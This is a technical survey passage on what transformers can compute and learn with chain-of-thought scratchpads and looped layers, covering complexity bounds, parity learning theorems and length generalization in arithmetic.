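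The construction works for every finite automaton, including S5, and needs no position encoding. It assumes that numbers have on the order of log n bits, that layer normalization can act on a chosen part of the hidden state, and that attention is saturated, which means it puts all its weight on the highest score and splits it evenly in a tie. The last assumption matters a great deal on long inputs. When the model looks for symbol 100, symbol 101 scores only about five billionths lower, so ordinary attention would need enormous weights to tell them apart. The scratchpad that Liu and colleagues used avoids this search by putting each state right after its symbol.

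### From logarithmic to polynomial chains

Merrill and Sabharwal extend the construction to Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each machine step, the transformer writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. The tape never appears in the text. Attention finds the head's position by adding up the moves so far, and reads a cell by retrieving the latest token that records a write at that position. This requires a form of attention in which each token attends only to earlier tokens and not to itself.

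A transformer thus needs about t tokens to simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly (n + t)² steps, since the transformer attends to all earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. Most of the following results come from these two simulations.

| Written tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
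|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| On the order of log n | Only problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| On the order of n | Every finite automaton, and anything a Turing machine does in linear time |
| On the order of n² | Whether a directed graph has a path between two given nodes |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |

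With a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input, a transformer cannot recognize every context-free language, the kind of nested structure found in programming languages, unless there is a parser for all such languages that runs in close to quadratic time. No such parser is known. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can simulate every Turing machine if the chain may be of any length.

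Merrill and Sabharwal did not find any concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues give a simple reason to expect that so few steps can't solve any problem outside TC0. A circuit can try every possible scratchpad in parallel. If the model writes ten tokens using two symbols, there are 1,024 possible scratchpads. The circuit checks every token in each one at the same time, testing whether the model would have written it after the tokens before it. Exactly one scratchpad passes every check, and the circuit outputs its answer. When the scratchpad's length is proportional to log n, where n is the input length, the number of candidates is polynomial in n and the depth stays constant, so the circuit is still in TC0. A scratchpad of a thousand tokens would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so the argument no longer works.

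Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove a similar contrast for two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations, both modulo a prime. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can answer directly for inputs of every length. But a transformer of constant width can write out the solutions step by step, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations.

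In the arithmetic scratchpad, the model does one operation per line and copies the rest of the expression. Modulo 7, the expression 3 × (2 + 4) − 1 becomes 3 × 6 − 1, then 4 − 1, and then 3. The copying makes the text grow roughly with the square of the expression's length. A fixed stack of layers has room for the total number of operations but lacks the depth to do them in order.

Most of these separations depend on TC0 ≠ NC1 or a similar conjecture. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves a separation without such a conjecture. For any reasonable budget of r(n) ≥ n steps and any ε > 0, transformers can solve some problem with on the order of r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with on the order of r(n). For example, they can solve strictly more problems with n^1.01 steps than with n.

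A classical theorem says that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Combined with the simulations above, it implies that transformers can solve more problems when their step budget is raised to the ninth power. Le and colleagues show that a much smaller increase is enough, using a padding argument. Suppose that n and n^1.01 steps were equally powerful. Any problem solvable in n^1.02 steps could be padded with blank symbols to a length N for which N^1.01 = n^1.02, and N steps would then be enough to solve the padded version. Since a transformer can write the blanks itself, it could solve the original problem in at most about n^1.01 steps. Budgets of n^1.01 and n^1.02 would therefore also be equally powerful, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the ninth-power result. The proof does not identify a natural task that needs the extra steps, and it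 does not cover chains shorter than the input.

### Programs and automata in a loop

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) constructs a looped transformer that works like a simple processor. Its input is a table in which some columns hold data, some hold a program's instructions, and some serve as working space, which includes a counter for the current instruction. Each column has a position vector that serves as its address. In each pass, the network fetches the current instruction and the numbers it refers to, carries out the instruction, stores the result and updates the counter.

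With enough memory, general computation needs only one instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a given line of the program if the result is zero or negative. According to *Loom* (2026), Giannou and colleagues needed ten layers to implement this instruction. *Loom* describes a network that handles 22 instructions in eight layers by turning each one into a subtraction. It also describes a compiler that translates part of the C language into these instructions. The weights of both networks hold only an interpreter, and the algorithm is part of the input. By contrast, a model that learns parity from examples has to learn the transition table and store it in its weights.

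For automata, Liu and colleagues' pairwise composition would need far fewer passes than one per symbol, but each of its layers has a different look-back distance built into its weights, and a loop uses the same weights in every pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that repeating the same weights is enough. For each regular language, one transformer can correctly classify inputs of any length n by repeating a block of eight layers about log₂ n times and then applying nine final layers.

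To send information to the right positions in each pass, the network has to divide with remainder. Merrill and Sabharwal do this in seven layers. To divide by 3, each position that is a multiple of 3 stores its quotient. Every other position copies the quotient from the nearest multiple of 3 before it, so positions 6, 7 and 8 all hold 2. Each position then computes its remainder by counting the earlier positions with the same quotient, which gives 0, 1 and 2 for these three. A later position can then get the result of 7 ÷ 3 by attending to position 7, which holds the quotient 2 and the remainder 1.

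Another difficulty is that a transformer layer can only add to the hidden state, not overwrite it. Each pass therefore has to subtract its temporary values before it ends, or they would interfere with the next pass.

An ordinary stack of layers can do the same computation for strings up to some maximum length. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols, and 80 layers for 440,000. By these estimates, each doubling of the length takes four more layers, although the block in their theorem has eight layers.

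Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped transformer can simulate m steps of chain of thought with m passes. Their construction appends m blank tokens to the input, and each pass fills one with the information the original model would have written at that step. The looped model needs somewhat more width and a few more attention heads than the original. This construction uses only a small part of what a loop can do, because each pass could update all the blank positions at once.

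### Parallel work, memory and randomness

Each pass of a looped transformer updates every position, whereas writing a token only requires computing one new position. For an automaton with 1,000 input symbols, the scratchpad construction runs the model about 1,000 times in sequence, and each run computes vectors only for the new position because the model can store those of earlier positions. The logarithmic loop takes ten passes over 1,000 positions, or about 10,000 updates. The parity loop that shifts the row by one place takes 1,000 passes and a million updates, so it needs far more computation than the scratchpad and about as many sequential steps.

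*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) makes this comparison precise for deterministic tasks. It represents a computation as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose arrows lead from each result to the operations that use it. The number of written steps grows with the number of nodes, and the number of passes grows with the length of the longest path. When a network multiplies 1,000 permutations in pairs, the graph has 999 nodes but only ten levels, so a loop needs far fewer passes than a scratchpad needs steps. When the task is to square a number repeatedly modulo a prime, each operation needs the previous result, so the loop needs as many passes as a scratchpad needs steps. Xu and Sato's model is allowed to use different position information in each pass. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) points out that the deterministic comparison in Xu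 and Sato's 2026 follow-up also allows the width to grow with the input.

A scratchpad can store more than a looped transformer. With n positions, a fixed width and numbers of about log n bits, a looped transformer can hold only on the order of n log n bits, however many passes it makes. To store more, it needs extra positions, such as Saunshi and colleagues' blank tokens. A chain of thought adds a position with every token, though attention then has to cover an ever longer text.

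Zhou and Lu describe a range of models between the two methods. Their transformer makes L passes for each token and simulates one step of a machine in each pass, so it writes only every L-th state. With L = 3, the text might show the states after steps 6, 9 and 12, while the states after steps 7, 8, 10 and 11 exist only as vectors. Both the number of tokens and the stretch of text that attention covers shrink by a factor of L, but the total number of passes and the amount of stored information stay the same. The length of the text therefore no longer indicates how much sequential work the model has done.

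This construction is difficult because each pass can read only what earlier positions stored during the same pass. In the second pass at a token, for example, the model can read what previous tokens stored in their second passes, but not in their first or third. Zhou and Lu's simulated machine keeps its data in queues, and they choose the queue lengths so that each item comes to the front in the right pass. With L = 3, a queue of length 7 works because 7 − 1 is a multiple of 3. L can grow only up to a fixed root of the machine's memory size, and the stored values for the input must be in place at the start. Zhou and Lu do not count the computation needed to produce these values or show that reading an ordinary prompt would produce them.

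A model that writes a chain of thought can choose each token at random and base later steps on that choice, whereas the passes of a loop are deterministic. For example, a model may have to pick a solution to a puzzle so that every solution is equally likely. It can choose the first entry with a probability equal to the share of solutions that contain it, write it down, and continue with the smaller puzzle that remains. According to Zhou and Lu's summary of the 2026 follow-up, Xu and Sato prove that chains of thought with random sampling have an advantage over loops in approximate counting and sampling. The proofs depend on further assumptions.

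### Precision, position and fixed weights

The theorems make different assumptions about the network. In the table, n is the input length and t the number of written tokens.

| Construction | Bits per number | Position information | Same network at every length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata and Turing machines, by writing | Order of log(n + t) | None needed | Yes |
| Circuits, by writing | Constant | Vectors that describe the circuit | No |
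| Arithmetic and equations, by writing | Order of log n | A vector for each position | Not guaranteed |
| Padding for the step hierarchy | Order of log(n + t) | Vectors that depend on n | Weights yes, position vectors no |
| Automata, in about log n passes | Order of log n | Must distinguish the first position | Yes |
| L passes per written token | Constant | Distances that depend on n and L | Weights yes, distances no |

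Precision of order log n is a mild assumption in practice, since numbering a million positions takes only 20 bits. Saturated attention is less realistic, but both of Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions and that of Le and colleagues use it. Zhou and Lu show that ordinary softmax attention can reproduce it exactly in 32-bit arithmetic if the highest score leads by at least 256, because the weights of all other positions then round to zero. The layer-norm hash produces much smaller gaps between scores, so their result does not directly apply to it.

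Only the two automaton constructions use one network for all input lengths without position information that depends on the length. They show that a transformer can implement a general rule for every finite automaton, either by writing steps or by repeating layers.

### How short a scratchpad can be

Li and colleagues' argument about trying every scratchpad also implies that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a scratchpad for S5 has to grow faster than log n. This lower bound is far below the roughly n tokens that the automaton construction uses. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) compare lengthening the scratchpad with other ways of enlarging a model. About log n passes are enough for any regular language, but an ordinary transformer without written steps would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial.

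The best evidence for a lower bound on the number of passes a looped transformer needs comes from deciding whether a graph is connected. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem in about log n passes. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformer layers to rounds of communication between many machines that each have little memory. All known methods for sparse graphs take on the order of log n rounds there, and researchers conjecture that no method can use fewer.

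The bound for parity requires no conjecture if precision is constant. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) considers transformers with a fixed number of layers and a width of order log n. Such a transformer with a scratchpad of S tokens can be converted into a constant-depth circuit without threshold gates, of size roughly exponential in S. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that such a circuit of depth d needs size exponential in n^(1/(d−1)) to compute the parity of n bits, so S must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

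This power can be very small. For a circuit of depth 11, the bound is the tenth root of n, which is about four tokens for a million symbols, ignoring constant factors. The result therefore rules out logarithmic scratchpads for very long inputs but has little bearing on the input lengths models handle in practice.

Steifer's main result concerns hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers whose state has a fixed size. In the task, a model reads a bit string and then a position j, and must output the XOR of the j-th bit and the string's parity. For 1011 and j = 2, the bit is 0 and the parity is 1, so the answer is 1.

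A hybrid with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can solve this task without a scratchpad. The recurrent layer tracks the parity, and the attention layers find the position and look up the bit. The construction represents each bit as two tokens because its type of recurrent layer cannot flip its state in a single update. The position vectors depend on the input length n, so each length needs its own network. An attention-only model needs a scratchpad that grows as a power of the input length, since the task includes parity.

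A purely recurrent model fails for a different reason, and a scratchpad does not help. It processes the whole string before it receives j, which specifies the bit to report. If two strings leave it in the same state, it must give the same answer for both at every j. The strings of length n produce at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ different lists of answers, so the state needs at least n − 1 bits. A model with a smaller state has already lost information it needs before it can start writing.

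Some open language models already combine recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3-Next's 48 layers, for example, alternate between runs of recurrent layers and attention layers, so lower bounds for attention-only transformers do not carry over to it.

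## Why showing the intermediate steps makes a rule learnable

Weights that track parity or S5 exist, but training still has to find them. A scratchpad can help by letting the model do more computation and by providing a training target for every step, so that a wrong intermediate state produces its own error signal. Training on these targets is called step supervision. Researchers often combine it with teacher forcing, in which the model reads the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. At test time, it has to rely on the steps it wrote.

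Parity helps distinguish the two contributions. At any fixed input length, a shallow transformer can compute parity without writing intermediate steps, but it often fails to learn to do so when trained only on final answers.

### What final answers reveal about parity

Most of the theorems concern a version of parity in which only k of the d input bits count, and the learner does not know which. Suppose the rule is the parity of bits 2, 3, 5 and 8 in a string of eight. In 01001101 these bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 1 because the number of 1s is odd. The learner sees only the string and the answer.

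Knowing bit 2 does not help to predict the answer, because the sum of the other three relevant bits is equally likely to be odd or even. Knowing any two or three of the four does not help either. A learner that has found three of the four positions still predicts no better than chance, so its error rate does not reflect its progress.

Gradient descent needs such partial progress. With squared error, one part of the gradient depends only on the model, and the other measures how well the target correlates with the changes in output that small changes in the weights would cause. If bits are written as +1 and −1, a parity is the product of a subset of the bits, and the products of two different subsets have zero correlation. The squared correlations between a given change in output and all these parities have a fixed limit on their sum, so the change cannot correlate strongly with many of them.

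Averaged over all candidate subsets, the squared size of the informative part of the gradient is therefore at most the model's mean squared gradient divided by the number of candidates. With 32 relevant bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates, so the informative part is typically less than a billionth of the model's gradient on a single example, which is below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

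Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend this argument to finite data. They assume that k grows in proportion to d, that the model's gradients are at most polynomially large, and that an adversary may add a small error to each gradient. With exponentially many examples, a learner that makes polynomially many updates does no better than one that always outputs zero, halfway between the two answers. With polynomially many examples the guarantee is weaker, because two parities correlate by chance at about 1/√n in a sample of n examples, so the gradient can carry some information about the correct parity.

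The final answers contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per input bit for whether that bit is in the subset, so Gaussian elimination can find the subset from roughly d examples. The theorem applies to learners that access the data only through averaged and slightly noisy gradients. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, add that the earlier negative result they rely on covers full gradient descent but not stochastic gradient descent, which can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point.

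### Sensitive functions have fragile solutions

Transformers struggle with parity even when every bit counts and the learner doesn't have to search for the relevant positions. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this by average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity, average sensitivity equals the length of the string, so it is 4 for four-bit strings such as 1011. It is 1 for "what is the first bit?" and grows only with the square root of the length for "are most bits 1?"

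When attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit moves the average by about 1/n. The network has to magnify this small shift to change its answer. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a vector by its spread, so a very small spread gives a very large factor. But this also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer's sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, even a tiny random change to its weights will substantially change its predictions on long enough inputs. For parity with answers of +1 and −1, the mean squared change is at least about 1, as large as if every answer were replaced with zero. The proof requires the hidden vectors to have more than twelve times as many entries as the network has layers. In their experiments, the trained solutions for parity became more fragile as the training strings got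 longer, while those for the majority question did not.

Networks that compute parity directly therefore occupy a very small region of the space of possible weights, and the region shrinks as inputs get longer. Hahn and Rofin note that this is no longer true with a scratchpad. Each state then depends only on the previous state and one input bit, however long the string is.

### Splitting parity into two-bit steps

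The four relevant bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 can be combined in a tree. The first pair gives 1 XOR 0 = 1, the second gives 1 XOR 1 = 0, and the two results give 1 XOR 0 = 1. Writing out all three results gives the training text three targets instead of one.

Each target is still uncorrelated with either of its two inputs alone. But to learn the first step, the model only has to find the correct pair among the 2,016 that 64 bits can form. In Kim and Suzuki's analysis, attention starts uniform, so every pair contributes equally to the gradient. In the +1 and −1 notation, the step target times the product of the correct pair is +1 in every example, while for a wrong pair it is +1 or −1 equally often. Over 100,000 examples, this product averages 1 for the correct pair and typically about 0.003 in magnitude for a wrong one, so the gradient increases attention to the correct pair.

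The signal is even simpler if the scratchpad records a running result, combining one relevant bit at a time. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1 for our example. The previous result is always available as the latest token. If that result is 1, the next one is always the opposite of the next relevant bit, and no other input bit matters. A single input position now correlates perfectly with the target, and training has to find it among 64.

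### What the parity theorems assume

Wies and colleagues proved the first positive result of this kind, for a simple recurrent network rather than a transformer. If each step depends on a bounded number of earlier results, a polynomial number of examples and updates is enough to learn a polynomially long chain. The bound on examples and updates grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a single step, so each step must have few inputs. Teacher forcing does little harm in this setting, because the error rate at test time is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates.

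The theorem covers every problem solvable in polynomial time, since each gate of a polynomial-size circuit can be a step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these problems from final answers alone. The theorem shows that a network can learn a procedure from worked examples, but whoever writes the examples must already know the circuit to supply the correct value of every gate.

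For transformers, Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer model trained with teacher forcing can learn any hidden parity in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than d² examples. Their model starts with zero attention weights and attends by position only. Its feed-forward part is a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their XOR, so the model only has to learn which positions to attend to. With polynomially many examples, the proven advantage over training on final answers is modest, one update instead of a small power of d. An exponential advantage is proven only for exponentially many examples.

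Wen and colleagues instead measure the advantage by the number of training examples needed. They prove that a one-layer transformer can compute the hidden parity without written steps, but that learning to do so takes a number of examples exponential in k if training makes a constant number of passes over the data and has too little memory to store many examples. With written steps, the number of examples needed is nearly proportional to the input length, and after training each written token attends almost entirely to one relevant bit. The proof also covers training the feed-forward part, but it assumes fixed token vectors and a convenient set of starting weights.

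Their experiments with standard GPT-2-style models agree. On 100-bit inputs, a one-layer model without written steps had not learned parities of four or more bits after ten million examples. With written steps, it learned every parity they tried, from 20 relevant bits to all 100.

The assumption of only a few passes through the data matters, because with many passes a model can learn hidden parity without written steps. On 20-bit inputs with six relevant bits, Wen and colleagues trained models without written steps on the same 10,000 examples a thousand times, and nearly all of them reached perfect accuracy on new inputs. Written steps still helped greatly, since a model trained with them needed only five passes through the data. Oddly, a model without written steps that succeeded with 50,000 repeated examples failed with a million. The chance correlations in small samples may be part of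 the reason.

### Extra passes without step targets

Kim and Suzuki also separated the effect of having room for intermediate steps from the effect of training on them. They applied a one-layer transformer repeatedly to its own output, so that it could compute the parity of 32 hidden bits out of 64 in stages. They varied what the training error measured and used 100,000 examples for every version.

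| Training error | Earlier steps the model reads in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, after 31 passes | Its own | No learning |
| All 31 steps | Its own | Errors on steps fall, final answer stays at chance |
| All 31 steps | The correct ones | Learns the parity |
| All 31 steps, with a consistency check | Its own, blanked until reliable | Learns the parity |

The model in the first row has the same layer as the one in the third row and makes as many passes as that model does at test time. Some setting of its weights therefore solves the task, but in training its attention stayed almost uniform and its output close to zero. Replacing the repeated layer with a stack of different layers did not help. The gradient bound predicts this failure because it does not depend on the architecture. If the final answer is the only target, extra passes or tokens cannot restore the signal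 unless they make the gradients enormous.

In the second row, errors accumulate, so the last XOR gets no useful input until all the earlier ones are correct. The check in the fourth row uses random unlabelled strings to detect levels of the tree that the model has not yet learned, and sets everything above them to zero. Kim and Suzuki prove that a version of this method learns the parity in log₂ k updates, one per level.

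The models in these experiments feed back numbers rather than sampled words, and hidden parity is close to a worst case for gradient-based training. The results do not rule out that looped transformers can learn easier tasks from final answers alone.

The opposite case, in which a model is trained on the steps but does not write them at the end, can work. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trains a one-layer transformer to write the running parities, then removes them from the text one by one, starting from the left. It proves that the model ends up giving the hidden parity in a single step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂ k layers, which learns in log₂ k stages from polynomially many examples. This training can only work if the network is deep enough to compute the answer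 in one run.

Step targets can also fail to teach the intended task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies a graph in which several arms lead away from a start node. The model receives the shuffled edges, the start and the end of one arm, and must write the path between them, for example 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Only the first node after the start, 12, is hard to predict, because the model has to trace the arm backwards from 2 to find it. With teacher forcing, the model then sees the correct 12 and can predict 6 by looking up one edge, and so on along the arm. Nearly all the targets therefore train the model to look up single edges instead of searching.

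Models trained this way chose the correct arm no more often than chance, even on nine-node graphs. When Frydenlund hid some of the earlier nodes during training, the models had to follow several edges at once. They then learned the task on small graphs, but succeeded less often as the graphs grew. The written path lists the correct intermediate nodes, but not in the order in which a model can work them out.

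### Learning to track states

The parity theorems so far concern inputs of one fixed length, but there is reason to expect small steps to help on longer inputs too. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer trained on an easier task called even pairs, which amounts to comparing the first and last symbols of a string. It shows that the model can compute the parity of a whole string without further training by repeating this comparison, each time on its own previous result.

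In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that an idealized attention head generalizes to longer inputs if each predicted token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones. Their proof also assumes a form of locality, but suitable position numbers can remove the need for this assumption. In their experiments on synthetic tasks, length generalization improved steadily as the number of relevant tokens fell.

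In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer state-tracking tasks, including multiplying permutations. They also work out how far the trained model generalizes beyond the training lengths. This is the first such training guarantee for a task outside TC0, if TC0 and NC1 differ.

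In their format, every state has a name. The problem of finding the parity of 1011 would be written "b = flip(a), c = keep(b), d = flip(c), e = flip(d), a = 0", and the model continues with "b = 1, c = 1, d = 0, e = 1". To compute d, the model needs the current state, "c = 1", and the next action, "d = flip(c)". Attention can find both clauses because they share the name c. The feed-forward part then applies the flip to 1 and gets 0.

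In the proof, training has two stages. The first uses single-step problems, which contain only the two relevant clauses, so uniform attention is enough for the feed-forward part to learn the transition table. The second stage freezes the feed-forward part and trains attention on two-step problems. The entries of the attention matrix that match a name with itself grow fastest, because the same name appears in both the current clause and the clause to be fetched.

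How far the model generalizes depends on how much attention goes to irrelevant clauses. The transition table works the same way at any length, but each additional clause takes a share of the attention. The second step of a two-step problem has four clauses, two of them irrelevant. Suppose these two together receive 1% of the attention in training. The last step of a 100-step problem has 198 irrelevant clauses, and if each keeps the same weight relative to the relevant ones, together they receive half of the attention. If the two irrelevant clauses received only 0.01% in training, the 198 would receive about 1%. Huang, Wen and colleagues use the term "attention concentration" for the focusing of attention on the two relevant clauses.

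### How the task's algebra limits the range

When exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as in a counter modulo 6, training on one and two steps concentrates attention heavily on the relevant clauses. The share of attention on irrelevant clauses falls below a constant times d^(−c), where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The model is then almost always correct on problems of up to about d^c steps.

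For permutations, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee: it ensures correct answers only up to twice the training length, though it does not prove that further generalization is impossible. The state here is the place of a single item, and 24 of the 120 permutations of five items move the item in place 1 to place 3. A clause with the wrong permutation can therefore still lead to the right next state. Huang, Wen and colleagues call such clauses distractors. Attention to a distractor does not increase the training error, so training can stop improving while some attention is still misplaced.

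Distractors cannot be the whole explanation, because they are nearly as common with counters as with permutations. One random permutation in five has the right effect on a given item, and one random clause in six contains the right action in a counter modulo 6. Another difference in the proof is that the feed-forward part gives equal weight to the action and the current state for counters, but learns unequal weights for permutations. Unequal weights make it harder to keep attention balanced between the two relevant clauses.

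Self-training can extend a model to longer problems. A model that is reliable on problems of length L can also solve problems of length 2L, so it can train on its own solutions to them. Doubling the length at most doubles the misplaced attention, which is still small enough for the most probable answers to be correct. Training on these answers reduces the misplaced attention again, and the model can then solve problems of length 4L. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that about log d rounds are enough to reach the longest problems the vocabulary allows. Correct labels are necessary only for the first, short problems.

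They tested this with a one-layer transformer trained on problems of length 5, counting an answer as correct only if the model wrote every state correctly on its own. On the counter modulo 6, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to length 160. On S5, it dropped at much shorter lengths. After three rounds of self-training, at lengths 10, 20 and 40, the S5 model also reached length 160.

The attention maps only partly support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers shuffled the clauses, attention still followed the shared names. On longer S5 problems, attention to the clause with the next action weakened, as the theory predicts. But on longer problems in the counter task, attention to the clause with the current state weakened sharply without a drop in accuracy. Huang, Wen and colleagues conjecture that attention to the action clause matters most.

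The proof greatly simplifies training. It uses exact averages over all possible problems instead of a sample, trains the two parts of the network separately, and fixes most of the attention matrix at zero, leaving only the parts that compare names. The network's width also has to grow with the length of the problem, because each step uses a new name and the width is proportional to the number of names. The theorem therefore does not provide one network that is correct at every length.

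The format also makes the task easier. Each clause enters the network as a single unit, so the model doesn't need an extra layer to connect neighbouring tokens, and it can use the names to find the next clause. In an ordinary string such as 1011, no name connects a written state to the next input bit, so the model has to find that bit by its position.

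## Scratchpads that carry parity and arithmetic to longer inputs

In early experiments with parity scratchpads, models could not find the next input bit when inputs were longer than those in training. Researchers have since tried labels, pointers, shared position numbers and repeated copying to make this lookup work on longer inputs.

### Long addition as text

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced scratchpads for transformers in *Show Your Work* (2021). They wrote out the steps of long addition as text and trained language models to produce this text before the sum. For 29 + 57, the model writes four lines.

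| Text | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | Copy the problem, with a carry of 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0 |
| 0 8 6 | Put the last carry in front |

Each line of the scratchpad copies the remaining columns and drops the finished one, so the next two digits to add are always the last digits of the two numbers. The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. On numbers with nine or ten digits, models without the scratchpad failed completely, while those with it improved steadily as model size increased.

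Nye and colleagues also expected written states to limit the build-up of small errors. A vector can drift a little at every step, but writing the value it represents as a digit rounds the drift away. This removes small errors but can't correct a digit that is already wrong.

### Why the lookup breaks

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a larger increase in length than one or two digits. They fine-tuned pretrained language models to compute the parity of strings with up to about 20 bits, then tested them on strings of up to 40. Without a scratchpad, models from 244 million to 64 billion parameters all failed on the longer strings. The researchers then added a scratchpad after the input that lists the running parity at each bit, so 1011 is followed by 1101. The models were again nearly perfect at the training lengths and again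 failed beyond them.

On long inputs, even the first few states were often wrong. After writing three states, a model has taken as many steps on a 40-bit string as on a 10-bit string, so neither accumulated errors nor an unfamiliar number of steps can explain these early mistakes.

The distance between a state and its input bit can explain part of the failure on longer inputs. With one separator between the input and the scratchpad, the model has to look back as many places as the input has bits, even at the first step. A model trained on up to 20 bits has never had to look back more than 20 places, but with a 40-bit string it has to look back 40 places from the start.

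Anil and colleagues tested this explanation by padding the inputs and scratchpads with dummy symbols, so that the distance was the same for every string. Padding helped, but the models still made many errors on long strings. The researchers concluded that these errors were mainly caused by distractors, the other input symbols that attention has to ignore. In a bit string, the 1s to ignore look exactly like the 1 the model needs, and longer strings contain more of them. Liu and colleagues' scratchpad avoids both problems by putting each state right after its bit.

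A model with 128 billion parameters did much better without fine-tuning when its prompt included a few short worked examples. Anil and colleagues presented parity as a series of coin flips. An input sentence might be "(4) Then Williams flips", and the matching scratchpad step "(4) After Williams flips, coin turns to tails". With short examples like this, the model could often follow as many as 20 flips. Fine-tuning on such prompts improved it further, and its error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad instead of jumping at new lengths.

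Anil and colleagues credit in-context learning, the ability of a pretrained model to pick up a pattern from its prompt. But the format may also have contributed. Every step repeats a number and a name that match just one input sentence, so the model can find that sentence by its label instead of its position.

### Labels in the input

Zhou and colleagues added such labels, which they called index hints, to the plain parity task. A letter precedes each bit, and the letters always come in the same order. The scratchpad starts with `+`, which means even. For each 1 in the input, the model then writes that bit's label and the new parity, using `-` for odd. The string 1011 becomes `a1b0c1d1`, and the scratchpad is `+a-c+d-`.

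After writing `c+`, the model has to find the first label after c that has a 1 next to it. That is d, so it writes `d` and changes the plus to a minus. This step doesn't require computing how far back d is. The format also skips the zeros, which don't change the parity.

Zhou and colleagues trained 20 models from scratch at each training length and tested them on 50-bit strings. Some models had perfect accuracy after training on strings of up to 30 bits, and all of them did after training on up to 40 bits. Models without a scratchpad did no better than chance on strings only five bits longer than those in training. The researchers designed the scratchpad format to have a short program in RASP-L, as their conjecture about length generalization requires.

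The format also mattered in more recent experiments. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, an ordinary step-by-step format for parity failed on longer strings, while a format that records changes of value worked on strings up to twice the training length. Adding markers called signpost tokens to the chain of thought markedly improved accuracy on longer inputs for S5 and Boolean formula evaluation. The paper suggests that index hints help for the same reason.

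Newer models without a scratchpad still have the original problem. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, from September 2026, tested a version of parity that accepts a string only if its count is even and below a fixed limit. Transformers failed on longer strings, although they handled similar counting and majority tasks well.

### Reversed sums and long carries

For addition, Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with an answer written from the lowest digit up, so 54 + 37 = 91 becomes `a5b4+a3b7>b1a9`. The letters are the hints and mark which digits share a column. The reversed answer lets the model add from right to left, as people do.

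This format needs no written carry, because the digits being added and the answer together determine it. The digits being added are enough unless a column sums to 9. In that case, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and went on to the next column, and a 9 means that there was no carry.

The hardest test used 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Most models that wrote the answer in reverse passed once the training numbers had more than 40 digits, but none that wrote it in the usual order did. Index hints were still enough for the usual-order models to solve random sums longer than those in training. Long carries are rare in random sums, so a rule based on only a few neighbouring columns is nearly always right.

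Zhou and colleagues then changed the training data so that short and long carry chains were equally common. Models that wrote the answer in the usual order now generalized too, so the earlier failure came partly from training examples that a simpler, wrong rule could fit.

### One visible state at a time

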